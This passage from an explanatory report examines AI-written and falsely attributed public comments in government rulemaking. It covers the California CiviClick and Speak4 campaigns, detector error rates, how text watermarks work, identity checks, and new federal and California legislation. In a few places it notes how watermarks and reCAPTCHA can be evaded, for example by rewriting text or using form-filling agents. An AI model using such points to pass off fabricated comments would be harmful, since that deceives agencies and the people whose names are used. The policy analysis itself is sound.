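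Some of those totals look absurd, such as the one for a maintenance order on one model of Airbus aircraft, which lists 656,575 comments received and four posted. Marcum and Haddad cannot prove that anyone inflated the count, and they note that agencies sometimes post one letter to stand for thousands of identical ones. In a random sample of 300 proposed rules, most counts were close to the number posted. Still, the flaw misled reporters, who wrote of 500,000 comments on a rule about federal grants when the site had posted fewer than 165,000.

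None of this shows that an agency changed a rule because of a false total. But Marcum and Paine (2026) note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that a docket that passes 100,000 comments can attract a lot of press. Until September, a campaign that wanted headlines didn't need a language model or a list of stolen names.

### False names in the California campaigns

The South Coast staff found several reasons to doubt the emails. One thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several sent under different names came from the same CiviClick address. The staff contacted 172 of the people named. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* (2026) that five answered. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it.

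Three denials are enough to justify an investigation but not to estimate how many emails were false. If the five people who replied were a random sample of everyone named, the true share of false emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample probably wasn't random, because someone who discovers a forgery has more reason to reply than someone who clicked on a form and forgot about it. The district said it could not draw a definitive conclusion.

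The part AI played is even less clear. Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, said that the company had approached more than half a million people from its database. In *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, the sponsored interview in Campaigns and Elections, he boasted that the messages were personalised rather than standard form letters. He has since denied using AI to write them, though he confirmed to Takemura that his company offers clients AI tools for writing messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, does not believe the denial. The district did not conclude that AI had written the emails. The headline "AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision" therefore presents as fact both that AI wrote the comments and that they swayed the decision, though nobody has established either.

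Whether AI wrote the emails makes little difference to the three people who denied writing them. If their account is right, somebody attributed to them words that were not theirs, and a human copywriter could have written those words as well as a language model. AI may have made the emails harder to recognise as a single campaign, but they aroused suspicion anyway. In North Carolina, where CiviClick's emails supported a gas pipeline, two county commissioners found out that emails were false by replying to the supposed constituents, who had no idea what the commissioners were talking about. Kreps and Kriner, by contrast, took replies as a sign of credibility.

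A second Californian campaign involved far fewer emails. The Common Sense Coalition, a group organised by the business association Bay Area Council, used a platform called Speak4 to email board members of the Bay Area Air District, which was considering its own pollution rules. The emails, which called for more study of the rules' economic effects, stayed out of public view until a watchdog group obtained 85 of them through a records request. The San Francisco Chronicle then found at least ten people who said they had not agreed to the emails sent in their names, according to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026). One of them, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, called his letter "forged".

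Ten out of 85 is a firmer finding than three out of five because it sets a minimum of about 12% for that batch, but it does not cover the other 75. In *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, Green (2026) treats all 85 as letters that no concerned resident wrote or sent, which the evidence does not establish. Speak4 advertises its use of AI, as CiviClick does, but that does not show who or what composed these emails.

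Green adds that Chevron gave the Bay Area Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The Chronicle exposed the emails in March, before that quarter began, so the payment is poor evidence that Chevron funded them. In the spring the district's staff recommended a one-year delay to a rule phasing out gas water heaters. The Council's side claimed victory, though its emails were only one part of the lobbying.

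In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate both campaigns, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Takemura found that no formal investigation had begun by then, and no prosecutor appears to have announced one since. An investigator with access to the two companies' records could establish fairly quickly who had agreed to what, and probably which emails a language model wrote.

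## Detection, identity checks and new law

Investigators with access to company records can work out afterwards who wrote a comment and who agreed to it. An agency has to decide what to do with the comment much sooner, usually with only the text, a name and perhaps an email address. In their 2023 Brookings essay, Kreps and Kriner suggested several defences for agencies: software that recognises machine-written text, watermarks, better-trained staff, and more use of polls and town meetings.

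### Detection software and watermarks

Detection software looks for patterns typical of language models, such as a preference for predictable words. Kreps and Kriner cited research in which the software's accuracy came close to 90%. Even at that accuracy, it is much less useful in a docket where people wrote most of the comments.

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 comments, 100 of them AI-written, and its detector is right 90% of the time on both kinds. It flags 90 of the AI comments and also 90 of the 900 human ones, so half of the flagged comments are by people. A program that simply labelled every comment human would be right 90% of the time too. In general, if a share p of the comments are AI-written and the detector is right with probability a on both kinds, the share of flagged comments that really are AI-written is

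pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)).

With only 10 AI comments in the thousand, this share falls to about 8%.

The same detector is more useful for estimating the share of AI-written comments in the whole docket. Suppose it flags 90% of AI-written comments and 10% of human-written ones. If it flags 18% of the docket, the agency can estimate that (18 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 10%, of the comments are AI-written, though it still cannot tell which ones. This requires error rates for the models people are using now, but the figure Kreps and Kriner cited is from the time of GPT-3. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in July 2023, four months after their essay, because of low accuracy.

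Even a correct flag does not prove fraud, since people may use a chatbot to put their own views into words.

A watermark is a pattern that the model's developer puts in its text. In one common design, a secret key splits the possible next words in half at each step, and the software nudges the model towards one half. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. People would choose them about half the time. If the model chooses them 70% of the time, a 200-word comment will contain about 140 instead of 100, which is very unlikely by chance. But a 25-word comment would contain about 18 instead of 12 or 13, and roughly one human comment in 50 would score as high by chance.

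Rewriting the text weakens the watermark, and a campaigner can choose a model that doesn't add one. Kreps and Kriner hoped that common standards would eventually let officials filter their mail for watermarked text. California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in September 2026 by SB 1000 (bill text in CalMatters, 2026), requires developers to put hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio where technically feasible, but not in text.

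### Local knowledge, polls and meetings

Some legislators in the 2020 experiment said afterwards that they could recognise AI emails because they knew how their constituents wrote. Kreps and Kriner advised staff to look for contradictions, bland wording and, above all, a lack of local detail. They expected the mistakes to become rarer as models improved. A campaigner can now also fake local detail easily by giving the model the name of a school or road, and can ask for a plainer style. A real resident who writes formally may come under suspicion. The advice was always less useful to a federal agency, which hears from the whole country.

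Polls and meetings have held up better because they do not depend on spotting fakes. In a random-sample poll, the pollster chooses whom to ask, so nobody can gain influence by sending more messages. Online polls open to anyone lose this advantage because software can fill in a questionnaire as easily as a comment form. Attending a town meeting takes effort, which restores some of the signal that Kreps and Kriner saw in letters, though meetings favour people with a free evening.

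Neither can replace a docket. A poll could have shown the Coast Guard how people around the Great Lakes felt about live-fire practice, but it would not reveal an error in an agency's cost estimate. Kreps and Kriner were mainly advising legislators, who can choose how much weight to give their mail. Agencies must consider the relevant comments they receive, regardless of poll results.

### Checking that a person stands behind a comment

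Identity verification deals with false names directly, and its simplest form is a confirmation email. The agency sends a link to the address given and accepts the comment only after someone clicks it. This catches campaigns that use strangers' real email addresses without telling them, but not campaigns that create their own addresses. Disposable addresses were common in the 2017 net neutrality docket.

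Tests such as reCAPTCHA, which try to tell people from software, can stop a simple script. But a hired worker can pass the test and paste in letters under a hundred names. AI agents may weaken such tests further. The California Senate privacy committee describes agents that can browse websites, fill out forms and submit text without human review.

An agency can also ask for a postcode and check whether it matches the name or lies in the area the rule affects. This would expose some invented residents, but not a campaign that uses real names and addresses from a voter list.

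Another option is to contact a sample of the people named. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed commenters at ten agencies for a 2021 report. Among those whose comments included an email address, an estimated 48% to 87% confirmed their comments, depending on the agency, while 5% to 30% said they had not made them. Some may have forgotten, but false attribution appears to have been a problem well before ChatGPT. At eight of the agencies, most comments had no email address, so this kind of survey could not reach the people behind them.

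About 400 replies would be enough to estimate the share of false comments in even a very large docket to within five percentage points, if the people who reply are typical. That condition is hard to meet, since few of the people the South Coast staff contacted replied. A sample also cannot show which of the remaining comments are false.

All of these checks may discourage real people from commenting. Marcum and Paine describe a 2026 Census Bureau proposal that would exclude undocumented immigrants from the count used to divide seats in Congress. Undocumented immigrants have a clear interest in that rule but also good reason not to give the government their names and postcodes. A worker reporting that an employer ignores safety rules may also hesitate to give a name. GAO notes that the law does not require agencies to collect or verify commenters' identities, and that agencies must consider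 what a comment contains rather than who sent it. An agency could accept anonymous comments for their arguments and leave them out of any count of support.

### Federal practice and advice

Regulations.gov checks very little. According to OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide from the federal workplace safety agency, commenters choose whether to file as an individual, as an organisation or anonymously, then complete a reCAPTCHA test. The site sends a confirmation email only to people who tick a box to request it, and the email is just a receipt with a tracking number, so it does not verify anything.

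Regulations.gov has become stricter about bulk filing. Frontanes (2026), in *Regulations.gov Guided Copy/Paste Workflow Now Available*, told users of the campaign software EveryAction that outside systems could no longer submit comments for supporters. Supporters must now copy the prepared text, open the site and submit it themselves. This account comes from a software vendor and is not official. If it is right, a firm with a list of names can no longer use outside software to submit comments for those people, though it could still fill in the form repeatedly. Genuine campaigns will probably lose supporters who don't complete the extra steps.

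ACUS's modest 2021 recommendation suggested reCAPTCHA and software that groups duplicate comments, and encouraged agencies to explain what kinds of comment would help them most, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021). It also advised agencies to welcome identical comments as a single submission with many signatures, as Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments* reports. That would save staff time and show that the comments came from an organised campaign, but not whether the people named had signed.

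ACUS has since returned to the subject. In April 2026 it sought consultants for six projects, including "Processing Public Comments in Rulemaking", according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026). On 26 October ACUS asked the public for comments on how agencies process the submissions they receive. Marcum and Paine count an average of about 279,000 published rulemaking comments a year on Regulations.gov from 2008 to 2015, rising to 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025.

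Representative Clay Higgins of Louisiana introduced the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), which would require agencies to verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human submitted each electronic comment. Agencies would also have to label mass comments, and could post one example with the number of similar submissions.

The bill would have agencies check that a human submitted a comment, but not that the person named on it had consented. Someone who pasted in thousands of letters under stolen names would therefore pass its central test. Agencies would have to adopt policies on computer-generated comments within one year, but GAO would have two years to recommend ways of identifying them.

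### California's SB 1159

California has already passed a law, SB 1159, which state senator Christopher Cabaldon wrote partly in response to the South Coast emails. Both houses passed it with no votes against, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. Under California's usual timetable, it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor's announcement, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), mentions only comments at local government meetings, but the law also covers state rulemaking, environmental reviews and requests for public records, among other things.

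Under these laws, "person" and similar terms such as "member of the public" exclude AI systems, autonomous agents and robots. Companies and associations still count as persons, which fits awkwardly with the law's finding that participants are supposed to have "consciousness, moral agency, deliberative judgment".

The new definition may change little. The Assembly privacy committee observed that no government agency currently treats AI as a person, so "it is not entirely clear what effect this bill will have". AI-generated comments normally arrive under a human name, and the definition does not help an official decide whether that person agreed to the comment.

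People may still use AI to take part, including as assistive technology for a disability, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". Asking a chatbot to draft one comment is clearly allowed. The law gives no number, so it is less clear whether someone may use an agent to comment on forty proposals in a month.

The most important part is a separate ban on knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a real person appeared before a government agency, submitted information to it or otherwise engaged with it. California's earlier law on deceptive bots covered only attempts to sell something or influence an election, so the ban fills a gap. It also addresses the harm that matters most to people whose names a campaign has used without permission.

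But the ban applies only if the culprit used AI. A firm that put stolen names on letters written by its own staff would not break it. The template comments of 2017 might also fall outside it, because the law defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and simple word substitution may not qualify. In a case like South Coast, where the company denies using AI to write the messages, a prosecutor would have to prove AI use as well as the false names. The ban specifies no penalty or enforcer. Other laws against impersonation may apply, but a ban on false attribution by any means would have been simpler and broader.

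SB 1159 also lets agencies use a "disclosure verification tool" that meets the standards of the AI Transparency Act. These tools check whether a particular developer's system created or altered an image, video or audio recording, but the standards do not require them to check text. An agency might use one on a suspicious video but could not rely on one for the written comments that were a main reason for the bill. The law does not forbid other detectors, though those would again risk false accusations.

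Two civil liberties groups opposed the bill. Oakland Privacy warned that officials would decide which comments were human without clear criteria, and might have to invade commenters' privacy to decide accurately. It noted that people can already comment at local meetings anonymously or under an alias. It also feared that governments would answer unwelcome speech with "you're not human, you're an AI". The First Amendment Coalition worried about the bill's effect on reporters and researchers who use AI to send records requests to many agencies. Both groups argued that agencies already had ways to handle excessive requests.

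Amendments proposed in June 2026 added the allowance for people who use AI and the ban on false representation. The allowance addresses the concern that a disabled person could lose the right to comment by using AI. It gives less protection to a researcher who sends the same request to 400 agencies, because doing so may not count as "ordinary participation". The enacted law still has no criteria for deciding that a submission came from an AI and no procedure for contesting that decision.

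Some of the bill's supporters overstated the evidence. In a letter that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted, local government associations wrote that a consultant had used AI to generate 20,000 emails and that "many" people had told staff they knew nothing about them. Only three people had said so, and no one has proven that AI generated the emails.

### Filtering comments with AI

Kreps and Kriner also suggested using AI to identify inauthentic messages and classify what constituents care about. Agencies including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention have started on the second task, and Lee reports that the Department of Transportation is using AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment.

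The 2023 Brennan Center report that Kriner co-wrote supported such uses, but only with safeguards. In a passage quoted by the Senate privacy committee, it called for systems accurate and suited to the task, and warned that bias could end up "diminishing the voices of specific communities". For example, a system that misreads comments in unfamiliar dialects could make a community's objections look weaker than they are, and the agency might not notice.

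The harm a detection error does depends on how the agency uses the software's results. If the software groups similar comments and staff can still read them all, someone can correct a mistake, but an agency that discards every flagged comment may never discover the error. In the example of 1,000 comments, it would discard 90 that people wrote themselves. It would also lose any sound objection among the 90 flagged comments written by AI, and a court could fault it for failing to respond.

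Discarding comments could also damage the legitimacy the filter was supposed to protect. People have less reason to accept a rule if a program may have rejected their objections before anyone read them. An agency could reduce this risk by having staff read a random sample of flagged comments and publishing how often the software was wrong.
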